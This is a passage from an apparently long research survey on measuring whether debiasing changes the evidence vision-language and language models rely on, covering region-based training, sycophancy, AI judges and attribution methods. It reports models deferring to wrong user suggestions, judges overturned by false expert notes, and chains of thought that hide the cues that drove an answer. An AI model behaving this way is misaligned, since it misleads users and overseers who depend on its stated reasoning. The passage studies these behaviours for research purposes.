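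Reich and Schultz did not repeat the control with irrelevant regions, so some of these gains could still come from regularization. As a partial substitute, they kept the corrected object information but marked objects by location alone, so that more than half of the marked objects were wrong. The gain from VISFIS fell from 6.3 points to 3.9, and the gain from attention alignment fell from 3.6 to 1.5. The gains from HINT and SCR fell by 0.7 and 0.4 points. This suggests that VISFIS and attention alignment learn from which objects are marked, while the evidence for HINT and SCR is weaker.

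The results were less consistent elsewhere. With LXMERT, a transformer model, and the same corrected data, VISFIS raised accuracy by 2.8 points and SCR by 0.1, while HINT lowered it by 2.2. On VQA-HAT, where the marks come from people who uncovered blurred images with a mouse, VISFIS raised the share of grounded answers from 8.37 to 18.73 percent, but accuracy only rose from 28.56 to 28.62 percent. The evidence a model uses can therefore change with almost no change in accuracy. Similarly, accuracy on VQA-CPv2 rose whether or not the marks were right. Reich and Schultz caution that the object annotations for VQA-HAT are sparse, which makes the correction harder to apply.

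The 2020 result on HINT and SCR still holds. The later study used different data and object descriptions, so it offers a reason why the marks made so little difference on VQA-CPv2, but no evidence that the original gains came from grounding. However, it does overturn the broader conclusion that training on marked regions cannot improve grounding and accuracy together.

### Replacing the object in the image

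Reich and Schultz also built a test in which a model nearly always needs the relevant object to answer correctly. They took questions whose answer is the name of an object, such as "cat", and replaced the object's description in the model's input with that of a dog or another animal. The question stayed the same, so a model had to respond to the change to get the new answer right.

An UpDn model trained on the original data answered 40.09 percent of the unaltered questions correctly, and one trained with corrected object information answered 41.67 percent correctly. After the replacement, the first scored 16.27 percent and the second 64.36 percent. The two models therefore used the relevant object very differently despite their similar accuracy on the unaltered questions, although neither had any region training. The edited objects resemble the corrected training data, in which relevant objects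 always match the answer, so the gap may be smaller on real photographs.

### Grounding in current vision-language models

Current vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images, are far more capable than UpDn, but their answers can still be hard to trace to the image. In *Evaluating Visual Language Models on Visual Grounding for Visually Impaired People*, Azim, Borg and colleagues (2026) masked segments of photographs to find which ones affected the answers of two small open models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen2.5-VL 3B. The overlap between these segments and the human-marked region, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover, averaged only 0.45 and 0.43. Azim and colleagues warn that poor segmentation could explain the low overlap, and their averages do not separate correct answers from wrong ones.

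Other recent work has models identify their evidence. The benchmark *VISTAQA* (2026) counts a response as correct only if both the answer and the image region that the model outputs with it are valid. In one setting of *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), models answered with 58.7 percent accuracy but gave both the right answer and the right supporting parts of the image only 9.0 percent of the time. However, the regions a model cites may differ from those its answer depended on. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that attention in the deeper layers of vision-language models consistently falls on the relevant regions, but this doesn't establish that the answer depends on them either.

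Jojic, Li and Zhou (2026) continue region training with labels that come from interventions in *Don't Just Look, Intervene*. They used an image generator to replace one part of an image at a time and labelled the parts whose replacement lowered two large models' confidence in the right answer. They trained Qwen3-VL 8B to direct its last layer's attention to these parts. For comparison, they also trained it on boxes drawn by three other models. The table shows how much each set of labels overlapped with human-marked regions and how training on it changed accuracy from the 82.33 percent reached by training on answers alone.

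| Source of region labels | Overlap with human-marked regions | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
| VisCoT | 0.20 | −1.49 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 0.38 | −1.31 |
| Molmo2 | 0.63 | +0.69 |
| Interventions | 0.74 | +3.47 |

Here, unlike in the 2020 experiment, the less accurate labels lowered accuracy. This is some evidence that the gain depends on the regions, though the comparison includes no random regions. The overlap also comes from only 50 questions, all of which the intervention method could label. With two other ways of training on the labels, the gain from interventions was 0.17 and 1.14 points.

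Jojic and colleagues judge the trained models by accuracy, so it remains unclear whether their answers depend more on the labelled regions. One test would be to replace those regions again on questions that the model answers correctly both with and without region training.

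## Language models given a suggested answer that is correct

For a language model, the cue can be in the prompt. The user may write "I think the answer is B", or a note may report an expert's verdict. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with a user's view, even a mistaken one. If B is correct, a model that copies the suggestion and a model that solves the problem both answer "B".

There are four possible cases, depending on whether the suggestion is correct and whether the model would have been right without it.

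| Answer without the suggestion | Correct suggestion | Incorrect suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The answer normally stays right | The model may switch to a wrong answer |
| Wrong | The model may switch to the right answer | The answer normally stays wrong |

Most tests count how often a model switches from a right answer to a wrong one. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) focuses on these switches, which it calls regressive sycophancy, and calls switches from wrong to right progressive sycophancy. When the suggestion is correct and the model would have been right without it, the answer normally doesn't change, so neither measure shows whether the model used the suggestion.

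### Training a model to answer as if the suggestion were absent

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, used a model's own answers to train it not to defer to suggestions. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a multiple-choice question without a suggestion and recorded its reasoning and answer. They then added a remark favouring a randomly chosen option and trained the model to give the recorded response anyway. This method doesn't require knowing the correct answers. They used 10,000 such pairs, half with written reasoning and half with only an answer, along with 10,000 ordinary instructions. They trained a control model on its own responses to unaltered questions.

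They measured deference as how often a model chose a particular wrong option when the prompt favoured it, minus how often the original model chose that option when the prompt did not favour it. The table gives the results in percentage points for datasets not used in training. For "Are you sure?", the figure is how often the model abandoned a right answer.

| Cue | GPT-3.5 | Control | Consistency training |
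|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests a wrong answer | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Prompt includes the same question with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Prompt includes an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Average of eight cues not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The suggested option was random, so it was correct in some training examples. Chua and colleagues wanted the model to learn neither to follow suggestions nor to avoid them. However, an example whose suggestion matches the recorded answer does little to train the model to ignore it, since following it leads to the same answer. The other examples train the model to ignore suggestions. In the evaluation, the suggested answer was always wrong, so the fall from 23 to 3 is only indirect evidence about how the model responds to correct suggestions.

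Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied the same method to Google's Gemma and Gemini models and compared it with training on internal activations. Activation training minimises

loss = average over layers l and tokens t of ‖h(t, l) − h₀(t, l)‖²,

where h is the model's representation of a token when the prompt contains a suggestion, and h₀ is the original model's representation of the same token without one. The average covers only the tokens after the suggestion. The model can therefore still draw on the words of the suggestion when it writes its answer.

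Irpan and colleagues also tested only wrong suggestions, using MMLU, a set of exam-style questions with four options. Every column below except the last gives the percentage of questions on which a model chose the wrong option that the user suggested. The last column estimates how often a model that ignored the suggestion would still choose that option by mistake, assuming that the original model's errors without a suggestion fall evenly on the three wrong options.

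| Model | Original | Answer training | Activation training | Expected with no influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 51.1 | 38.3 | 36.0 | 13.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 29.6 | 20.0 | 17.6 | 7.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 37.9 | 26.0 | 26.7 | 11.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 32.2 | 20.5 | 19.9 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.0 | 10.8 | 13.3 | 3.2 |

By this estimate, training removed between 30 and 55 percent of the excess, except for activation training on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which removed only about 6 percent. A separate experiment supports the estimate. When Irpan and colleagues replaced Gemma 2 2B's activations with those from the prompt without a suggestion, the model chose the suggested option 14 percent of the time, close to the expected 13 percent. The trained models are much further from that level, so a correct suggestion probably still influences many of their correct answers.

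The training data also contained only wrong suggestions. A model could reduce its training loss by learning to reject whatever answer the user prefers. It would then score well on tests with wrong suggestions but make errors when the suggestion is correct. On average, every trained model still chose the suggested option more often than expected, so there is no sign of this overall, but it could still happen on some questions. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have learned to ignore too much.

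Similar behaviour also came with different internal changes. In Gemma 3 4B, answer training reduced deference about as much as activation training did, but moved the model's representations of prompts with and without a suggestion further apart. Activation training kept them close together and barely lowered the loss used in answer training.

### Learning deference from correct suggestions

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained models to defer using examples in which the user was always right. In each example, a user proposed the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it. A model could fit these examples by checking the arithmetic or by agreeing with every user. Africa and Mani then tested the models on mistaken users, such as one who claims that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6. They kept the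 models that had become sycophantic, so the experiment shows that correct suggestions can teach deference, but not how often they do.

Further training with seven consistency methods, including the two that Irpan and colleagues compared, usually made sycophancy worse. It fell in only 12 to 42 percent of runs, depending on the method. The gains on Gemma and Gemini may therefore not carry over to a model that has specifically learned to confirm what users say.

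### When a suggestion would correct a mistake

Some studies give models correct suggestions, but on questions the models first got wrong. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), a user offered the right answer to 1,000 such questions and added "I am not sure". Models fine-tuned against sycophancy accepted the answer 27.4 to 46.7 percent of the time. Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason adaptively accepted it 64.8 to 79.6 percent of the time.

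Rejecting a correct suggestion can be reasonable, because an unsupported opinion may deserve little weight. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) separated pressure from evidence. Models were pressed to give up right answers without being offered a reason, and were given a relevant reference note when their answers were wrong. They were then trained to resist the pressure. On a fact-checking dataset, the training made Llama 3.1 8B abandon right answers less often, by 32.9 points. It also made the model less likely to use the notes to correct wrong answers, by 48.9 points when the user presented the note as an opinion and 53.7 points when it appeared as a reference. On questions about little-known people and things, however, the same model improved in both respects.

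Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, found a similar trade-off after adding a fixed direction to the internal activations of Qwen3-4B. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the share of right answers the model abandoned fell from 6.1 percent to zero, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8 to 1.5 percent. Accuracy did not change. The model had apparently become more likely to keep any answer, right or wrong.

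An intervention like this could also stop a correct suggestion from influencing how the model answers a question it already gets right. The debiased model would then use different evidence from the biased model on an example both get right, but only because it had become resistant to suggestions.

Lee made these measurements with the model answering immediately. When Qwen3-4B could write up to 1,024 tokens before answering, it abandoned 13.6 percent of its right answers and corrected 43.2 percent of its wrong ones. With initial accuracy a, a correction rate c and an abandonment rate k, accuracy changes by

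(1 − a) · c − a · k.

Qwen3-4B was initially right 66.0 percent of the time, so the challenge raised its accuracy by 0.34 × 43.2 − 0.66 × 13.6 = 5.7 points. Counting only the correct answers the model abandoned would have made the challenge look purely harmful.

### Helpful and harmful flips in AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models to judge whether an AI agent has completed a task. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (*Grounded but Not Immune*, 2026) studied judges that can run code, query databases and inspect files. The suggested answer came in a note claiming that an expert had already reviewed the work and found that it met, or did not meet, all the requirements.

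Each judge assessed the work three times without a note, and the majority verdict counted. It then did the same with a note that contradicted this verdict. The harmful flip rate is the share of initially right verdicts that became wrong with the note, and the helpful flip rate is the share of initially wrong verdicts that became right.

Brown and colleagues tried four ways to reduce the influence of notes on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The last column gives the estimated effect on accuracy in percentage points, based on the judge's 74.7 percent accuracy without a note and the assumption that notes always contradict its verdict.

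| Mitigation | Harmful flips, percent | Helpful flips, percent | Estimated change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts | 18 → 5 | 30 → 12 | +5.2 |
| Requirement to cite evidence for each criterion | 18 → 16 | 30 → 19 | −1.3 |
| Guidance drawn from the judge's past runs | 18 → 8 | 30 → 13 | +3.2 |
| Second check of verdicts that the agent failed | 18 → 16 | 30 → 29 | +1.2 |

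Three of the four mitigations reduced helpful flips by more percentage points than harmful ones. Brown and colleagues emphasise this loss, but helpful flips also started from a higher rate. The instruction not to defer removed 72 percent of harmful flips and 60 percent of helpful ones. It would still raise accuracy overall, because the judge has about three times as many right verdicts to protect as wrong ones to correct. (The starting rates differ from the study's fuller counts for the same judge, which give 11 percent harmful and 33 percent helpful flips, so the estimates are rough.)

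Claude Opus 4.7 reached 747 right verdicts without a note. It kept 460 of them when a note contradicted them, so its other evidence was strong enough to outweigh the note. It abandoned the other 287, or 38 percent, compared with 11 percent for Sonnet 4.6. With a true note, Opus's 287 verdicts would very probably have been right too, and a reader could not have told from them that a note could override the judge's own findings.

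Brown and colleagues always gave the judge a note that contradicted its first verdict, so a judge that was right the first time never received a true note. The effect of a true note can't be inferred exactly from that of a false one. On database tasks, false notes claiming failure overturned 61 percent of correct verdicts, while false notes claiming success overturned 34 percent. When an agent has succeeded, a false note claims failure and a true note claims success, so their effects may differ in size.

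The mitigations provide indirect evidence of a change. The instruction not to defer reduced harmful flips by 13 points. If it did not change the verdicts given without a note, then in at least 13 percent of the cases the judge got right without a note, a false note made the verdict wrong only when the instruction was missing. The instruction would probably also have reduced the influence of a true note about the same work, although the verdict would have been right either way.

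A helpful flip does not always reflect better use of evidence. Brown and colleagues had three language models compare the judges' work with and without the note. They attributed 33 percent of helpful flips to a decisive new check, 38 percent to a different reading of the same evidence and 29 percent to simple deference. These categories depend partly on the judges' written reasoning, which may not show why a verdict changed.

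### Written reasoning as a record of evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before answering, a practice called chain of thought. This reasoning does not settle which evidence they used, because a model can follow a suggestion and then write an argument that never mentions it. On a question about oil spills, GPT-3.5 wrote that oil reduces the nutrients available to plants and chose option A. When Chua and colleagues added a cue favouring B, it wrote that oil breaks down and increases those nutrients. They read 1,040 responses in which a model had given the answer favoured by a cue. GPT-3.5 mentioned the user's suggestion in 4 percent of the relevant cases, and for most other cues neither GPT-3.5 nor the retrained models ever mentioned the cue.

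Models trained specifically to reason describe a cue's influence on their answers more often. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 did so in 59 percent of the cases where a cue affected its answer, compared with 7 percent for a non-reasoning DeepSeek model. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found misleading reasoning on ordinary questions without planted cues, including some from reasoning models.

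The influence of a correct suggestion may be especially hard to detect from what a model acknowledges. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 percent of the time. This may be because a wrong hint conflicts with the model's own solution, which gives it something to discuss, while a correct hint does not. The low rate doesn't show whether the model used the helpful hints without saying so or solved the puzzles without them.

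Written reasoning can also overstate a suggestion's influence. In Lee's experiment, OLMo-2 7B opened 80 percent of its replies to the challenge with a concession such as "You're right", but abandoned only 19.7 percent of its correct answers.

Even an accurate list of the facts a model considered may not explain its conclusion. In one case from Brown and colleagues, an agent called a museum's instrument a huqin, while the museum's title for it was "Erhu", which is a type of huqin. The judge without a note called this a minor inaccuracy and passed the work. The judge with a note claiming the work was incomplete cited the same facts, but called the name incorrect and failed the work. Someone reading only the second explanation could easily conclude that the verdict depended on the instrument's name.

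A stronger test changes the reasoning itself. *Lie to Me* describes earlier work that cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it to see whether the answer changed. If a model given a correct suggestion still answers correctly after a serious mistake is inserted into its reasoning, something other than the written reasoning supports the answer. That could be the suggestion or knowledge the model never wrote down, so the test should be repeated without the suggestion.

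### One question with three prompts

A direct test of debiasing gives the same question to the original and the debiased model in three forms: with a correct suggestion, with no suggestion and with an incorrect one. Ma and colleagues use a suitable measure in their analysis of model internals,

m = ln [ p(right answer) / p(wrong answer) ],

where the wrong answer is a fixed alternative. For this test, it would be the option that the incorrect suggestion favours.

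In an invented example with four options, three models each give the right answer a probability of 0.70 and each wrong answer 0.10 when there is no suggestion. A suggestion adds 3 to the suggested option's logit in the original model and 0.5 in the debiased model. In the third model, which has learned to avoid suggested answers, it subtracts 1. The table gives each model's probability of the right answer.

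| Model | Correct suggestion | No suggestion | Incorrect suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Debiased | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Avoids suggestions | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

When given a correct suggestion, all three models answer correctly, but the third model's probability for the right answer falls from 0.70 to 0.46, which is still higher than its probability for any wrong option. This drop is a mistake, but a test with only incorrect suggestions would not show it and would rank the third model highest.

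The change in m equals the amount added to the logits. The correct suggestion raises m by 3 in the original model, from 1.95 to 4.95, and by 0.5 in the debiased model. Comparing probabilities would work less well for confident models. If the original model already gave the right answer a probability of 0.99, the same suggestion would raise it only to 0.9995.

All three prompts are needed because either the suggestion or the model's own solution may be enough to produce the right answer, as either the box or the photograph often was in CIFAR-10. Only the prompt with an incorrect suggestion shows which one the model follows when the two conflict. A further prompt could mention an option without endorsing it, to test whether the effect comes from the suggestion or just from naming the option.

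For models that reason before answering, the test should allow full replies. Lee found that OLMo-2 7B never changed its answer when it had to respond immediately, but abandoned about a fifth of its right answers when it could write freely. The probability of a model's final answer depends on the particular reasoning it has written, so sampling many replies to each prompt and comparing how often they end in the right answer would give a fairer estimate.

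The right change in m depends on how accurate users are, so it is not always zero. If users are right 80 percent of the time and their mistakes fall evenly on three wrong options, a suggestion is twelve times as likely to name the right answer as a particular wrong one. The suggestion should then add ln 12, or about 2.5, to the suggested option's logit. If the user guesses at random, it should add nothing.

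## How to measure evidence agreement and use it to judge a debiasing method

The test with three prompts changes the cue and records how the answer responds. Researchers have also compared models in four other ways.

| Instrument | What it measures | What it needs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label agreement | How often two models give the same answer | Only the answers | It is always 100 percent on shared correct examples |
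| Attribution similarity | Whether the same parts of the input have high scores in both models | Gradients, or many runs on altered inputs | Scores vary with the attribution method, and one word can matter to two models for different reasons |
| Probes | How easily a new classifier can read the cue from a model's representations | Access to the representations, and labels for the cue | A model may represent a cue without using it |
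| Internal ablation | How much the output changes without an internal feature | Access to the whole network, and a way to identify features | Redundant features hide each other, and separately trained networks need not share features |
| Input interventions | How much the output changes when the cue changes | Edits that change the cue and nothing else | An edit may add a new cue, and two sufficient features hide each other unless both change |

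Correcting label agreement for chance doesn't help on examples both models get right. Attribution similarity is the easiest way to compare whole patterns of evidence, and input interventions are the best way to check its results.

### A precedent from image classification

In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) compared the evidence that three networks used. In one experiment, the task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and the cue was gender. The first network learned from 10,000 photographs, of which only 50 broke the link between blond hair and women. The second learned the same task from a much more even mix of photographs, and the third learned to predict gender.

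For each network, they divided every test image's attribution map into regions, ranked the regions by importance and took each region's median rank across the images. They then removed the part of the first and third networks' rankings that the second network's ranking could predict, and correlated the remainders. A high correlation means that the first network relies more on the regions used to recognise gender than the task seems to require. With one common architecture, the correlation was about 0.96 for the photographs and 0.9 for chest X-rays, where the cue was sex.

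As Achara and colleagues added training images that broke the link, the correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays and below zero for the photographs. A probe's AUC for predicting gender barely changed, from 0.982 on the most biased hair classifier to 0.972 on the balanced one.

As it stands, the method can't show whether two networks use the same evidence on examples both get right, because it pools all test images, including those the networks get wrong. It also needs images that line up with one another, as cropped portraits do when the eyes are in roughly the same place in each. Sentences don't line up this way, because the fifth word of one has no counterpart in the next.

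### A procedure for debiased models

The following procedure is a synthesis of methods from several studies, and no published study appears to have carried it out in full. It compares the debiased model's similarity to the biased model with the ordinary model's similarity to it. For each example, let b, o and d be the attribution vectors of the biased, ordinary and debiased models. The measure is

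Δ = average over the shared correct examples of [ cos(b, d) − cos(b, o) ].

A negative Δ means that the debiased model's evidence resembles the biased model's evidence less than the ordinary model's evidence does. Mathew's 4.85-point fall in label agreement is the same kind of difference, measured on the models' answers instead of their evidence.

1. State in advance what debiasing should change. *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match* recommends hypotheses of the form "if A, then B". For example, if the hypothesis sentence contains a negation word, then that word should have a smaller share of the total attribution after debiasing.
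2. Train several ordinary and several debiased models with different random seeds. Keep the architecture and training data the same.
3. Select the examples that the biased model and all the full models get right, and use this set for every comparison.
4. Compute attributions for the parts of the input that all the models receive, then calculate Δ.
5. Compare Δ with the variation between training runs of the same method.
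6. Change the cue in the same examples and compare how far each model's margin falls.

Using a difference between cosines removes some problems that affect a single similarity score. An attribution method that makes any two models look alike will probably raise both cosines, but the increase cancels only if it is the same for the ordinary and debiased models.

### How much evidence varies between training runs

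Two models can give identical answers and have unrelated gradients. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) prove this for classifiers with two labels in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*. They start with a classifier and any unrelated function that is bounded and reasonably smooth. They add a constant to the function where the classifier answers "yes" and subtract it where the classifier answers "no", choosing a constant large enough that the function's sign always matches the answer. The resulting function is a new classifier that gives the same labels as the original. Because adding a constant doesn't change a gradient, the new classifier has the gradients of the unrelated function, except near the boundary between the labels.

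Large differences also arise in practice. Black and colleagues trained hundreds of networks on each of several datasets, changing only the random seed. The table gives the average rank correlation between two networks' gradients on the same record. For comparison, the last column gives the correlation between one network's gradients on two random records.

| Dataset | Same record, two networks | Two records, same network |
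|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Seizure | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Warfarin | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Adult | 0.83 | 0.09 |

On the seizure data, two networks' attributions for the same record were hardly more alike than one network's attributions for two different records. These networks were designed for tables of numbers, so the values don't carry over to BERT. *Agree to Disagree* (2021) found the same problem with both gradient-based and perturbation-based attributions when only the seed, the order of the training data or the dropout rate changed.

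For BERT, the best evidence that training runs produce different models comes from the models' answers. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, but on HANS examples that swap the subject and object it ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes some of these models as using syntax and others as treating a sentence much like an unordered bag of words. Comparing a debiased model with only one ordinary BERT could therefore give a result that depends heavily on which kind the researcher trained.

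These 100 models could also help validate an attribution measure. If the measure tracks reliance on word overlap, the models that fail on HANS should score as more similar to a biased model that uses overlap, even on MNLI examples that they all get right.

Differences in accuracy can also distort the comparison. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French language model, 200 times and selected 100 models with nearly equal accuracy before comparing their explanations. Debiasing often lowers accuracy, so matching accuracy this closely may be impossible, but researchers can at least exclude runs that failed to train properly.

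Some attribution methods add noise of their own. SHAP estimates each feature's contribution by sampling combinations of features, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that SHAP's scores can change between runs on the same model and input. Researchers who use SHAP should repeat the calculation on a fixed model to separate this noise from the effect of retraining.

### A worked example with invented numbers

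The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a hypothesis-only model correctly labels 5,500 of 10,000 sentence pairs, and five ordinary and five debiased BERTs all get the same 4,600 of those right. The table gives each full model's average cosine similarity to the hypothesis-only model on those 4,600 pairs.

| Training run | Ordinary BERT | Debiased BERT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
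| 3 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Δ is 0.62 − 0.73 = −0.11. With a single run of each model, it could have been anything from −0.04 to −0.19, and two ordinary runs differ by as much as 0.07. Using 4,600 examples doesn't solve this, because more examples make each run's average more precise, but we still wouldn't know what another run would give.

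The spread across the five runs gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.15 to −0.07. A permutation test supports the same conclusion. There are 252 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and only two of them put all the higher values in one group and all the lower values in the other. If debiasing made no difference, the probability of such a split would be 2/252, or 0.8 percent.

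The fall in similarity could still come from noisier attributions, which would make a debiased model less similar to every other model. We can test for this by comparing runs of the same method. If two ordinary runs have an average similarity of 0.81 and two debiased runs have 0.79, the debiased models' attributions are almost as consistent as the ordinary models', so noise is unlikely to explain much of the fall.

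The last step is to change the cue. Suppose 300 of the 4,600 pairs are contradictions with a negation word in the hypothesis. Researchers reword each hypothesis to remove the negation but keep the meaning. Separately, they change the premise so that the original label becomes wrong. They also make an irrelevant edit as a baseline. The table shows the average margin of the original label and how much each edit lowers it.

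| | Ordinary BERT | Debiased BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Margin before any edit | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Fall after an irrelevant edit | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Fall after removing the negation | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Fall after changing the premise | 5.6 | 6.1 |

After we subtract the effect of the irrelevant edit, the negation accounts for 1.5 points of the ordinary model's margin (30 percent) and 0.4 points of the debiased model's (10 percent). The debiased model also responds more strongly to the premise. These differences and the negative Δ are good evidence that debiasing changed how the model reaches answers it already got right.

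If removing the negation had lowered both margins by the same proportion, the change in attributions would need another explanation. Conversely, Δ could be zero even if the debiased model responds less to the cue, because cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the scores.

### Attribution methods disagree

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested whether attribution methods favour certain words or positions even when no word matters. They trained BERT and ModernBERT, a newer model of similar design, on random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. The models had nothing to learn, so the highest-scoring token should have been equally likely to be in any position.

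The next table gives the distance between the top token's positions and an even spread, over ten training runs. A distance of 0 means no preference, and 1 is the maximum. One dataset contained only full stops and commas, and the other contained sequences of different punctuation marks.

| Attribution method | BERT, stops and commas | ModernBERT, stops and commas | BERT, varied punctuation | ModernBERT, varied punctuation |
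|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Gradient times input | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.03 |

LIME fits a simple model to a network's outputs on many altered copies of the input. LIME and integrated gradients had weaker preferences than the plain gradient, but every method had some. ModernBERT had a weaker preference for position than BERT on average, but a stronger preference for particular tokens.

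Two common checks did not reveal the problem. Sufficiency measures how much of a model's confidence remains when it receives only the top tokens, and comprehensiveness measures how much confidence it loses when those tokens are removed. Both were close to zero for every method on the punctuation sequences, including the plain gradient, whose scores strongly favored certain positions.

The models in this experiment performed at chance, and an attribution method may find more in a model that has learned its task. In a second experiment, the models learned to detect statements about causes almost perfectly, and the preferences were weaker, though BERT's attributions still slightly favoured the last sentence. The hypothesis usually comes last in an NLI input, so a similar preference could make BERT appear to rely on the hypothesis more than it does. This may account for some of the weight that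 Du and colleagues found on the hypothesis.

Researchers should calculate Δ with at least two different kinds of attribution, such as masking words and integrated gradients. If they give Δ different signs, the data don't support a conclusion about evidence. Agreement between methods is reassuring but not conclusive, because Kamp and colleagues found preferences in all six methods they tested.

### Deleting words creates unnatural inputs

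Omission scores depend partly on how a model responds to damaged sentences such as "Tom never home." *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) uses a simple case to explain why this is a problem. Suppose BERT learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and we measure a word's importance by replacing it with BERT's mask token. Every importance score then depends on the model's output when its only input is the mask token. Training never corrected that output, so it reflects the random seed and the model's pretraining rather than anything the model learned about the task.

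Hase and colleagues removed 20, 50 or 80 percent of the tokens from test sentences in five ways and measured the loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell least when they hid tokens from the network's attention or replaced them with the mask token. Deleting tokens, as the omission score does, lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than hiding them. Replacing tokens with zeros lowered it by up to 10.5 points more than using the mask token.

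They recommend training on damaged inputs as well, by adding a copy of each example that keeps the label but only 5 to 50 percent of the tokens. This raised accuracy on damaged inputs by up to 22.9 points and lowered accuracy on complete ones by an average of 0.7 points. It also reduced comprehensiveness scores by up to 24 points. Much of the confidence a model loses when researchers remove important words may therefore come from the strangeness of the remaining text.

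Training a debiased model on damaged examples, however, could teach it to rely on cues again. A damaged copy of the pair about Jobs might keep "never" and lose most of the premise, yet still have the label "contradiction". A model can learn to answer such examples only by relying on cues. Hase and colleagues did not test debiased models, so it's safer to leave the training unchanged, mask words instead of deleting them, and average over several runs. Rewording the cue, as in the last step of the procedure, avoids most of the problem with damaged inputs because it produces an ordinary sentence.

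### Differences in size and input

A biased model's attributions may differ from a debiased model's simply because the biased model is smaller or sees less of the input. In a hypothesis-only model, the hypothesis starts at the first position, but in a full model it comes after the premise. An attribution method that favours certain positions will therefore score the same words differently in the two models, even if both use them in the same way.

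Limiting the comparison to the words that both models see, as Modarressi and colleagues did for FEVER, leaves out how much the full models use the passage. Researchers can report that use separately, as the share of total attribution on the passage or premise.

The difference measure helps here because the ordinary and debiased models are the same size and receive the same input. But a poorly matched biased model can still hide a real change. If TinyBERT's attributions are so unusual that no full-size model's attributions resemble them, both cosines will be low and Δ will be close to zero whatever debiasing does. A Δ near zero is informative only if the ordinary model's similarity to the biased model is clearly above the level for unrelated scores. Shuffling the biased model's scores among the words of each example gives one estimate of that level.

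Another check is to repeat the comparison with a full-size biased model, like the one Utama and colleagues trained on very few examples. If Δ is negative with both this model and TinyBERT, model size is unlikely to be the reason.

### Choosing examples by correctness

The set of examples that both models get right depends on which models are compared. In *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, the ordinary BERT shared more correct answers with TinyBERT than with the hypothesis-only model. The set also changes when one debiased model replaces another, which can make the evidence appear to change when it hasn't.

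Suppose an ordinary model shares 100 correct answers with the biased model. The cosine similarity is 0.9 on 60 of them and 0.4 on the other 40, so the average is 0.70. A debiased model has the same similarity on every example but gets 20 of the 60 high-similarity examples wrong. On the 80 examples it still gets right, the average is (40 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.4) / 80 = 0.65. The average is lower only because the debiased model lost those 20 correct answers, even though the drop makes its evidence seem to have moved away from the biased model's.

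Using the same examples for every model prevents this. But each additional model can only shrink the set, and the remaining examples are increasingly those that any model would get right. Black and colleagues found at least one disagreement between training runs on 57 percent of the German Credit test records, compared with 4 to 10 percent on their six other datasets. Requiring every run to be right could therefore discard a large part of a small or difficult dataset.

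One weak debiasing method would also shrink the set of examples that all the models get right, leaving fewer for comparing the other methods. Researchers should report how many examples remain for each label, and repeat the analysis for each debiased model on the examples that it, the ordinary model, and the biased model all get right. If the two analyses give different results, the choice of examples affects the conclusion.

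### Reading evidence agreement beside accuracy

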